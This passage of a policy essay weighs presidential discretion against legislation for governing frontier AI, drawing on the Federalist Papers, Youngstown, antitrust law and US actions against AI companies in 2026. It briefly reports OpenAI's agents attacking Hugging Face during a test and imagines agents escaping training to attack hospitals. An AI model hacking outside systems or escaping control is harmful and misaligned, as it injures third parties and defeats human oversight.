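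Members of an assembly would need access to secrets that could move share prices, so they would have to accept restrictions on trading and on what they told their friends. They would also face the problem that defeated the board in 2023, because many employees might leave for a rival with no assembly if theirs rejected a model they had spent a year building. An assembly at one company also could not control how fast other companies developed advanced AI, and a strict one might shift the most advanced work elsewhere.

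OpenAI also has no obvious reason to agree to an assembly, or to keep one after it makes a decision the company dislikes. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have some leverage, because they supervise the nonprofit and used its restructuring to secure the safety committee's power to halt releases. They could ask for an assembly on similar terms if OpenAI needed their approval again.

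## The case for presidential leadership over regulation

On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, President Trump posted that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He added that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". As evidence, he said his administration had stopped Amodei and others from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things and would keep doing so (Chitwood, 2026, *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*).

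The post combines two positions: that AI needs few rules, and that the president should personally judge when to step in. Someone can hold either without the other. Londono (2026) favours light regulation but complains in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits. In *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the R Street Institute, a think tank that supports free markets, welcomed Trump's AI plan but wanted the administration and Congress to write a national framework together. Nuclear technology shows that presidential discretion is also compatible with heavy regulation. A US president can order a nuclear strike alone, while a federal commission enforces detailed rules on who may run a reactor.

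### An argument for presidential judgement

Someone who accepts both positions could defend them like this:

1. The dangers of AI and the rivalry with China call for quick, unified and sometimes secret decisions.
2. A president can make such decisions, while a legislature or an agency cannot.
3. The president answers to the voters.
4. Existing law already gives the president enough power over the companies.
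5. Detailed new rules would protect the largest companies from competition or slow the country down.
6. Therefore the president should judge case by case when to step in, and Congress should add few rules.

Alexander Hamilton argued for a version of Premise 2 in *Federalist 70* (1788), saying that good government needs "energy in the executive", partly to protect the country against foreign attack. He was trying to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the Constitution, some of whom feared that a single president would be too much like a king. He replied that one person acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than any group can.

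Premises 1 and 5 come from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). In his foreword, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance a national security imperative. The plan argues that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". *The AI Action Plan* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, described the White House plan as an executive-led strategy "with minimal reliance on Congress".

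Even so, the plan makes a case for few rules rather than none. The White House accepted that states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. *Superintelligence*, from The Cognitive Revolution, calls Dean Ball the plan's primary author. Ball opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Ball that year, said the new abilities of reasoning models had impressed Ball.

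### How far energy goes

Premise 1 is true of emergencies, but few decisions about AI's pace and direction are that urgent. Premise 2 is only partly true even in emergencies. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, the Federal Aviation Administration said it saw no basis for grounding the model. Trump announced the grounding himself a day later, acting while the agency hesitated. But when a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in January 2024, the agency grounded the affected planes the next day. Both times the government acted under powers that Congress had granted long before, and the thousands of pages of rules on aircraft safety did not hinder it.

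Hamilton also gives less support to premise 6 than to premise 2. In *Federalist 70*, he wanted a single executive alongside a large legislature, which he considered "best adapted to deliberation and wisdom". He wanted the executive to be energetic partly so that it would administer the laws steadily, which requires laws to administer. In *Federalist 75*, he opposed letting presidents make treaties alone, although treaties need secrecy and speed, because a president might be tempted to betray the country's interests for his own gain. A president making a deal with China on the pace of AI could face the same temptation, especially if he or his family had investments in the industry.

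### Whether existing law is enough

Trump is right that the government has some power over AI companies, since it used export control law to suspend two of Anthropic's models in June. But export controls are mainly meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they are poorly suited to a model that endangers Americans while its developer is still testing it. The main federal law against hacking also falls short, because it punishes only people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended its agents to attack Hugging Face.

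The economist Samuel Hammond defended a broader presidential power in *Ninety-five theses on AI* (2024). The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950, lets presidents direct industry for national defence, and in 2023 the Biden administration used it to make developers report on their most powerful models. Hammond thought this was prudent even for someone who doubts that superintelligence is near, because it gives the government more options if that doubt is wrong. Hammond's argument is probably the best defence of presidential power from outside the Trump administration, but it also defends mandatory disclosure, which Trump abolished when he revoked Biden's order.

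Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, relies more on the companies' own interests than on government powers. In September he told them they could control their own pace without a regulatory framework. He wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build ...", as quoted in Constantin (2026), *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He also told them to stop pretending that they needed an approval process to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay when a defective product hurts someone.

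Some of the administration's critics agree with Sacks about liability, including Lina Khan and, to some extent, the journalist Josh Marshall, who is otherwise critical of him. In Talking Points Memo's *AI Frontier Labs and the Loving Hand of Product Liability*, Marshall argues that technology companies have grown for 25 years without properly accounting for the costs they impose on others. But American courts still disagree about when software counts as a product. In the European Union, standalone software comes under strict liability from 9 December 2026, so victims won't have to prove that the developer was careless. Congress could do the same, but only by passing a law, and premise 4 is that no new law is needed.

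Following Sacks's advice to "agree" could also break antitrust law. About a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI and citing their public statements as evidence (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). A president can tell his officials not to bring such a case, but he can't stop customers from bringing one. The Defense Production Act lets him approve some agreements between competitors, which might protect the companies. So far the Trump administration has dismissed their request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

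### Who gains from detailed rules

Premise 5 combines a worry about speed with one about regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. In June, Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months (Moriarty, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance said on 14 September that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (Boak, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026).

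The conservative columnist Erick Erickson defends this view in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He says that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to regulate American airlines, approved no new major carriers in 40 years. He expects AI audits to have a similar effect because they are a fixed cost. A $10 million audit, for example, would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earned $50 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earned $50 million. Erickson also points out that investors in Anthropic fund many of the groups that want AI regulated. He discloses that Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote nearly all of the column at his request, though this is little evidence that Anthropic agrees with it.

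Hammond has a good answer to the point about fixed costs. He argues that safety tests and disclosures are not a meaningful barrier to entry if they apply only to training runs that cost at least $100 million. A $10 million audit would add at most 10% to the cost of such a run, and a startup that spent $5 million on training would be exempt. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to write the rules carefully and to check who pays the auditors. Sacks seems to accept this. He told Bloomberg that transparency and auditing standards were a good idea as long as the auditors had no ties to any AI company, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026).

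Trump gave a different reason for distrusting the companies. Garekar reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". But it is hard to see how rules strict enough to bankrupt Anthropic and OpenAI would also protect them from competition.

Companies can also try to influence a president who decides case by case, and the largest have the best chance of reaching him. On 14 September, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took a phone call from Trump on stage at a conference, and Trump said the fears about AI were a hoax. Few startup founders could expect such a call. Companies can capture regulators too, but agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and accept public comments, while the public has no right to hear what a president promises over the phone.

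### What voters can control

Hamilton thought that a republic is safe only if the executive depends on the people and they can hold him responsible. In a passage reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *In His Own Words*, he argued that one man is less dangerous than a small group, because the public will watch him more closely and he can't combine his influence with that of others. He was arguing against an executive council, but his point applies at least as well to the heads of a few AI companies. If Trump approved a model that caused a disaster, voters would know whom to blame and could punish his party, but they have no way to remove Altman or Amodei.

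However, the secrecy in premise 1 makes it harder for voters to hold a president responsible for approving a dangerous model, because they may never learn that he approved it or what his advisers told him about the risk. A president might need to keep the details of a security flaw secret for a few weeks, but he could use the same excuse to hide a bad decision until after an election.

Elections are also infrequent. Americans will not choose another president until November 2028, and at the current rate AI's time horizons will have grown more than eightyfold by then. The Constitution bars Trump from a third term, so he will not face the voters again. Hamilton warned in *Federalist 72* that a president who could not be re-elected would have less reason to behave well. Voters may still punish Vance or another Republican for Trump's decisions, which gives Trump some reason to care what they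 think, but less than if he could run again.

A presidential election also decides many issues at once. Suppose 70% of voters want AI to slow down, but only 5% vote on that issue alone, and those 5% split 70 to 30 as well. If the other 95% vote on economic policy and favor, by 53 to 47, the candidate who would speed AI up, he wins with about 52% of the vote. The people would have elected him, but his win wouldn't show that they wanted faster AI.

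Voters can elect a Congress that disagrees with the president, but this may not change much. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says that members of the Congress elected in November 2026 want heavier regulation of AI, but that any law will need to survive a presidential veto. Londono sees this as a chance for a light compromise. But 34 of the 100 senators could also block an override and keep in place a policy that most members of both houses oppose. Elections give the public some slow, indirect control over a president's AI policy.

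### Discretion without rules

A company that trains a new model needs to know what the government will expect when the model is finished. Trump revoked Biden's reporting requirement in January 2025 but did not issue a fuller order of his own until more than 16 months later. Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Sixteen months later, the administration suspended two of Anthropic's models on security grounds. Each decision may have been right at the time, but a company could not have planned for them all.

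Trump has also changed his mind about chips, the most important input to AI. He banned sales of some advanced chips to China and then, in July 2025, promised to let Nvidia and AMD sell them, according to *How the White House's Action Plan Aims to Build AI Leadership*. If the government's demands change this often, a company with $50 million to spend on safeguards may reasonably wonder whether to spend it on lobbyists instead. With a published standard, the company would at least know which safeguards were enough.

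A developer can obey every rule and still build something dangerous that nobody foresaw. A president with discretion can respond without waiting for a new rule. OpenAI used similar discretion when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for faults that its published thresholds did not cover. But regulators can also use discretion within legal limits. The Food and Drug Administration uses a great deal of judgement in approving drugs, but it works under a statute, has to give reasons and can lose in court. Scribner notes that Trump did not say which bad things his administration had stopped AI companies from doing, so outsiders cannot tell what standard he applied.

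### A president who uses AI to keep power

Perhaps the most serious objection to premise 3 is that control of AI could help a president escape the voters' control. Leaders who want to stay in power illegally have always needed soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some have fallen because those people refused. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could replace many of these people, so a leader would no longer need their cooperation. If a president could suspend any company's models without giving reasons, he could demand AI systems loyal to him as a condition of approval.

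Milder abuses are more likely. A company that depends on the president's goodwill might train its chatbot to criticize him less, and Londono warns that unclear powers over AI companies put constitutionally protected speech at risk. Trump has shown that he cares what people say about AI. After ordering federal agencies to call it "super intelligence", he wrote that people who rejected the new term would be "THE ENEMY!", according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump's Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*.

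A defender of presidential leadership can reply that the head of an AI company might abuse the same systems, and that journalists and courts watch a president more closely. This is a good reply to people who would leave AI to the companies, but it doesn't answer those who want Congress to limit both the companies and the president.

Steven Cash, a former CIA officer who runs an organisation of former national security officials, raised a related worry in November. In *All Hail the Superior Intelligence?* (Cash, 2026), he notes that Trump has started calling AI "superior intelligence". Cash argues that the word "artificial" describes something people made and can therefore govern, whereas "superior" places AI above them. He suspects that Trump sees himself as the only person entitled to deal with this higher intelligence on everyone else's behalf, like a pontiff standing between God and his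 flock. Cash finds this unsettling in a republic whose founders held that sovereignty belongs to the people.

Cash says he does not mean his analogies literally, and Trump's other remarks suggest a less mystical view of AI. Trump told Huang that robots would not take over the world, and he called the AI industry a "Golden Goose", which is something to own rather than obey. He may just like impressive names. But Cash's question about who governs AI doesn't depend on the name, because a president who thinks AI is an ordinary tool can still claim the sole right to decide how companies may use it.

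### Two presidents who defy the public

One way to test the argument is to imagine different presidents with the same power. Suppose that in 2028 Americans elect a president mainly for her healthcare policies. Most voters want AI to advance quickly because they hope for new medicines, but she turns out to believe that AI will probably kill everyone. She uses export controls to suspend every new frontier model, as Trump did with two of Anthropic's, and vetoes a bill that would stop her.

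Now suppose the winner wants AI to go faster, although most voters want it to slow down. Judging by the polls, this is roughly Trump's position today. The second president needs to do much less than the first. He can leave existing laws unenforced and veto new ones.

The case for presidential leadership is that the president won an election, can act quickly and relies on existing law. These reasons would apply equally to Trump's successor, so anyone who thinks Trump should have this power must accept that his successor could use it to stop AI altogether. A supporter who would be outraged by that, but not by Trump's use of the power, probably cares more about fast AI than about presidential leadership, and might prefer a law that protects developers from both presidents.

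Courts would restrain the first president more than the second. A company can sue over an order that suspends its model, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that courts should generally not review an agency's decision to leave a law unenforced. The first president's mistakes would also usually be easier to correct, because her successor could let the companies resume. Some of the harm could still be permanent, since patients might die waiting for a medicine and China might take a lead that the United States never closes. But no successor could correct the second president's policy if it led to a catastrophe that killed everyone.

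Neither president is necessarily wrong to defy the polls, since they record only raw opinion. Hamilton wrote in *Federalist 71* that when the people's wishes conflict with their interests, a president should resist them long enough for "more cool and sedate reflection". This argument could justify the first president in stopping AI for a few months while the public and Congress examined her reasons, but not for her whole term if they heard those reasons and disagreed. It is harder to defend the second president this way, because he would be giving the public less time to reflect before companies released more powerful systems.

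## How presidential power over AI companies has been used

Since February 2026 the Trump administration has blacklisted Anthropic, suspended two of its models, signed a voluntary agreement with it and five other companies, and investigated it along with much of the industry. Congress passed no new law authorizing these actions, so each depended on an existing statute or the companies' consent.

### The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic

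In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The following winter the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, and refused Anthropic's request to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

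A supply-chain risk is normally a supplier that might let an enemy tamper with equipment, such as a foreign maker of network hardware. The Pentagon relied on two laws that define the term differently. One covers purchases for sensitive military systems and concerns the risk of sabotage by an "adversary". The other, from 2018, covers federal purchases more widely and concerns the risk of sabotage by "any person". That wording includes an American company that argues openly with its customer, even though such a company is hard to describe as an adversary.

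Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts, so Anthropic sued twice and got opposite rulings. In August a federal court in California held that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The government may drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, but the First Amendment bars it from punishing a company for criticising the government. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

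The security argument is reasonable up to a point. A general who uses a model to plan supply routes would not want its developer to alter it mid-war because an executive objected to the fighting. But every developer can influence its own models, so the Pentagon could use the same argument to blacklist OpenAI or Google after the next disagreement. A contract could address the danger more narrowly by forbidding changes to a model in military use without the Pentagon's approval.

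Neither side in this dispute over the direction of AI proposed to let voters settle it. Anthropic wanted to set some of the limits on military use itself, and the Pentagon wanted its officials to decide within existing law. Congress could pass a statute defining when the military may use AI to watch Americans or choose targets, and those limits would bind every supplier. Without such a statute, a company that refuses some uses can lose the work to one that allows them.

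Anthropic could afford to fight the designation in court, and the designation did not stop it from going public in November. A startup that depended on federal contracts might have gone bankrupt before either court ruled, and would probably have given in long before then.

### Mythos and export controls

In June 2026, the White House banned Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over their cybersecurity safeguards. Earlier that year, Anthropic had withheld the first version of Mythos from general release because it was so good at finding security flaws, but that was the company's own decision.

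The ban relied on a 2018 export control law that lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. Congress was thinking mainly of things like chip designs and missile parts. A developer that sells access to a model online can't easily tell which customers are foreign, so an export rule can close the service to Americans too.

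A company has little chance of contesting such a decision in time. The 2018 statute exempts export control decisions from most of the law that businesses usually use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or went far beyond what the statute allows, but not merely that the decision was unreasonable. The suspension might be over before a court heard those claims.

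If the safeguards were weak, the government did well to act within days, and its response is the best example so far of the speed that supporters of presidential leadership promise. But outsiders can't judge whether the suspension of several weeks was too long, too short or unnecessary without knowing how weak the safeguards were and what changed before the models became available again.

The administration also has a gentler procedure, the voluntary reviews under its executive order of 2 June, but the framework for them was confidential. On 9 September a group of policy advocates asked Trump to publish it. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) praises his efforts on AI but objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier models. There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret, because a developer could train a model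 to pass them and criminals could learn from the results. Those reasons don't apply to the standards, which the government could publish without revealing the tests.

It is also doubtful that the reviews are fully voluntary, since a developer that has just seen the government suspend a rival's models may feel pressure to take part.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed a page of promises about safety. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The Accord rests on no statute. It describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

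1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
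4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

Several layers of checks can catch many more faults than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose the internal controls miss 20 of every 100 serious faults, and each later layer finds half of those that reach it. The team then misses 10, the auditor 5, and the board 2 or 3. But the later layers mostly check whether the controls work as designed. If 12 of the 20 missed faults are of a kind the controls weren't designed to find, the later layers may all miss them, leaving 13 faults instead of 2 or 3. An auditor who may look for anything is therefore much more useful than one who works through the company's own list.

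None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train stronger models, although Amodei had called for a slower pace only 17 days earlier. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Read the deal* that Trump said at another event the same day he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. Walker (2026) notes in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* that the promises resemble what the companies were already doing. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had promised President Biden that they would let outsiders test their models before release. The main gain from the Accord may be that Meta, whose head had distanced it from the calls for a slowdown, publicly accepted outside audits and a duty for its board. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", Basu reports, while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking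 responsibility.

A company that breaks the Accord faces no set penalty. Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", led by someone he would choose after consulting the industry, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The signatories accept that turning the four steps into laws may make sense "over time". The White House has made one of the promises more definite by setting a deadline of 31 December for hiring external auditors, but no AI safety statute would let officials fine a company that missed it.

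A company's public promise can have legal consequences because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. It has often done so when a company broke its own privacy policy. The FTC could bring a similar case against a developer that told customers an independent auditor checked its models but never hired one. It might choose not to, and neither customers nor rivals can force it to.

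### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The commission confirmed on 30 September, the day after the signing, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) calls the investigation the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents. The commission planned to demand documents and compel executives to testify. It also wanted information from METR, which evaluates models but does not sell them.

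A senior official told Reuters that the commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was concerned about the companies before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and that the attack made the matter more urgent. Ferguson had suggested the week before that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in a cybersecurity test and the agents then hack somebody. Walker reports that he has also accused AI firms of trying to panic Americans into demanding rules that would act as a "moat" against smaller competitors. He can consistently think both that the companies are careless and that they want rules that would suit them.

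The legal basis is the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive acts, as Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) explains. Since 1994 the Act has defined an unfair practice by three conditions:

1. It causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
2. They cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
3. Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh it.

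The attack on Hugging Face easily meets the second condition, because Hugging Face's users had no way of knowing that another company was testing agents. The first condition is harder to meet because the damage was small, and harder still for a catastrophe that has not happened and probably won't. In a 2016 data security case, the commission said that a small chance of a very large injury can meet this condition. An appeals court later threw out the commission's order for a different reason, so nobody knows which risks that reasoning would cover. The third condition would require a judge to weigh an AI model's benefits against its dangers, a value judgement that Dahl thought no expert could make for everyone else.

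Companies have more protection against the commission than under export controls. They can ask it to withdraw or narrow a demand, and if they still refuse, the commission needs a court order to make them comply. It can usually fine companies only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule, so a first offence may lead only to an order to change the company's behaviour.

The investigation could still uncover a lot. Anthropic can redact METR's published reports, but would have trouble withholding the same evidence from a federal agency with a court order. The commission must keep most of what it collects this way confidential, so the public might not see it, but at least some officials would know more than the companies choose to publish.

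Those officials may not be independent. Congress designed the commission in 1914 to have members from more than one party, but Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025. Ferguson attended the signing of the Accord, and within a week Trump appointed him to help run the administration's AI policy. Austin quotes an official at the commission as saying, "We need to win this SI race absolutely, and we are winning." A consumer regulator with that goal may hesitate to impose a remedy that slows AI companies down.

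### Whether the White House can switch antitrust law on and off

Under the Accord, the companies are to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices" for safety. Austin thinks this looks like a soft waiver of antitrust law, which the administration could withdraw if the companies tried to slow down. Her evidence is the order of events. Trump threatened the companies with his criminal and regulatory powers, then signed an agreement approving their meetings, and the next day his officials disclosed an investigation. This evidence is circumstantial, since the commission has described the investigation as a consumer protection matter. But the companies almost certainly know that the commission also enforces antitrust law.

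The president's officials can decline to enforce the Sherman Act of 1890, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but the president can't waive it. In 1940, oil companies argued in their defence that members of Roosevelt's administration had known about and encouraged their plan to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court ruled that the officials' approval could not make the plan legal. Customers, states and later administrations can therefore still sue over an agreement the White House supports, and customers who win get three times their losses. An agreement made in 2026 might still be open to prosecution when the next president takes office in January 2029.

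The threat is more real than the waiver, but it does not depend entirely on Trump. Courts usually weigh the good and bad effects of a technical standard shared by competitors, and many such standards survive. They are much more hostile to agreements between competitors to produce less, and a promise to train fewer or weaker models could look like one. Safety may not be a valid defence. In 1978 an association of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was needed because low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether this was true, saying that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that only Congress could make an exception.

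Austin is right that officials have too much discretion, but removing it would not make a slowdown legal. An AI company might argue that its case differs from the engineers' case because the danger falls on people who never bought its product, and buyers cannot escape it by choosing a safer supplier. This is a good economic argument, but few executives would want to be the first to test it in court and risk triple damages.

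Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The reply does not bind courts or customers, but it is usually public and gives reasons, so the administration would find it harder to approve one safety agreement and challenge a similar one. The administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", so they would probably not get an encouraging answer about a slowdown. A statute that allowed such agreements under public supervision would settle the matter much better.

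### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force to coordinate AI policy. According to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), it is led by Ferguson and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks are also members. The task force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should be responsible for. At the current rate, AI's time horizons will slightly more than double in that time.

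A president can make his own officials meet without permission from Congress, and people outside the government have little ground to object. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February, but the White House signed an agreement with the company in September. A group that includes the defense secretary and the head of the FTC could at least stop agencies from working against each other.

Descriptions of the Super Intelligence Force's purpose differ. Fox News put the aim in its headline, *Trump launching 'Super Intelligence Force' to ensure American dominance*. Christoph (2026), in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, an article about the group's first meeting in mid-October, describes the task as reining AI in without losing the American advantage. Both articles appeared in outlets friendly to Trump. Commentators were still debating what the Force was for two months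 after its announcement. Frances Townsend, who advised President George W. Bush on homeland security, argued that the White House should use it to win.

All the members Ruberry names hold office under Trump or advise him. Consumer groups, churches and other outsiders could at most advise the Force, without a vote on its report. A 1972 law generally requires federal advisory committees to have a balanced membership and open their meetings to the public, but it exempts groups made up entirely of regular federal officials. Sacks, who now co-chairs an advisory council, may not count as a regular official, so somebody could perhaps sue to open the meetings. The administration could avoid such a suit by removing him from the Force.

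The name of the Force comes from an executive order that Trump signed on the day of the Accord, directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". This is also within his power, since it only tells federal employees how to write. He can't change the words of existing statutes, and Basu reports that he asked Congress to put the new term into law. The order could cause confusion, and Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) had to explain in *AISN #83* that the Accord uses the term for AI in general. Under the official meaning, a law banning "super intelligence" would ban spam filters, so anyone drafting a bill on the more dangerous kind of AI will need to define it carefully.

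### Whether a president could halt a training run

None of these measures shows that a president may order an American company to stop training a model. The main precedent on presidents acting without Congress is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons, and he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3 less than eight weeks after the seizure. The majority held that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and that neither authorized Truman's order.

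Courts now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | Example for a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | Strongest | A statute lets the president suspend dangerous runs |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" | No statute applies, and agents are escaping from a data centre |
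| Forbidden it or shown that it disagrees | Weakest | A statute lets the government stop a run only with a judge's approval, and the president doesn't ask for it |

Truman was in the weakest position because Congress had considered letting presidents seize factories in labour disputes and decided against it in 1947. A president who halted a training run today would probably start between the strongest and weakest positions, because Congress has neither passed an AI safety law nor refused to give presidents this power. If it voted down a bill that would let the president suspend dangerous runs, the president's position would weaken.

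A president who wanted to stop companies from training advanced AI would first look for the existing statute that gave him the strongest legal position. Export controls fit badly, because a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff exports nothing. The Commerce Department might be able to keep foreign employees away from the work, which would slow many AI companies considerably but not stop them. A 1977 law on economic emergencies covers threats that come largely from abroad, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not allow Trump's tariffs. The Defense Production Act looks more promising because it lets a president make companies put defence work ahead of other business. He could perhaps require a developer to use all its chips for a government project, leaving none for training. A judge might well see this as a pretext if the government had no real use for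 the chips.

The reason for the order would also matter. Suppose a swarm of agents had escaped during training and was attacking hospitals, and the president ordered the developer to shut down the run for three days. Jackson accepted that urgent events could affect what a president may do when Congress has been silent, and few judges would want to let the run restart. But an order to every company to stop all frontier training until further notice would set national policy, which the justices in 1952 thought was the job of Congress. Truman lost that case even though the country was at war, he had good reason to fear a shortage, and he had promised to obey whatever Congress decided.

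Even an unlawful order could last long enough to be useful. Truman held the steel mills for most of the eight weeks before the final ruling, because an appeals court let him keep them while the case continued. If one company were halted for a similar period, its rivals' time horizons would grow by about 40% at the current rate. The company would fall behind, but investigators might have time to find out what went wrong. *Youngstown* is therefore a stronger barrier to stopping AI for years than for a few weeks.

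The precedent also protects only companies that are willing to sue. The steelmakers had little to lose by fighting Truman. An AI company may need an export licence for its next model and want a Pentagon contract while it is answering questions from the FTC. If the president called and asked it to stop or start a training run, it might decide that agreeing was safer than suing, and no court would consider whether he had the power to require it.

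## Congress, the states and the ballot

Congress could settle most disputes about a president's power over AI companies by passing a law. Many people who distrust both the companies and the president want it to go further and make the main decisions itself. Voters would then decide through the legislators they elect. Those legislators would write general rules for every developer, and an agency with technical staff would apply them to particular models. The United States already regulates medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors this way.

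### The argument for elected legislatures

1. Rules about how much risk AI companies may impose rest on value judgements, and they affect everyone.
2. Voters can replace the legislators who make those judgements.
3. A statute tells companies in advance what they must do, and officials what they may do.
4. An agency can supply the technical knowledge that legislators lack.
5. Therefore legislatures should write the rules and agencies should apply them.

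The main advantage of legislation over presidential discretion is that Congress can set the rules before a dispute arises. When the White House suspended two of Anthropic's models in June, no AI safety law set out how weak a model's safeguards had to be, how long a suspension could last or who could end it. Congress could have settled all of this before anyone knew which company would be affected, and the law would also have bound the next president. Congress also gives the losing side of a presidential election a say. About 75 million people voted for Kamala Harris in 2024, and many of them have a Democratic representative or senator who can amend a bill.

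Congress has an advantage over a citizens' assembly because it can already tax, spend and create crimes, and nobody needs to persuade a company or a president to accept its decisions. It can also strike bargains across subjects, such as giving developers faster permits for power lines in return for slower releases, which an assembly with one question to answer can't do. Voters can remove legislators who get it wrong, whereas assembly members leave once their work is done. But because assembly members don't run for re-election, they don't need donors.

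Premise 2 is only partly true. The 26 smallest states have less than a fifth of the population but elect a majority of the Senate, and a vote for a senator covers as many issues as a vote for a president. Still, hundreds of separate elections give a much more detailed picture of the country than a single election does.

### Whether Congress can do the job

Congress has a poor record on AI. Members had introduced dozens of bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) lists earlier bills on deceptive election material, high-risk AI systems and personal data that failed despite support from both parties. The new Congress will also find it hard to pass AI bills. Democrats could hold up to 56 Senate seats from January, according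 to a letter of 19 November from the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026). Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so even with 56 seats Democrats would need four Republican votes, and they would need 11 to override a veto.

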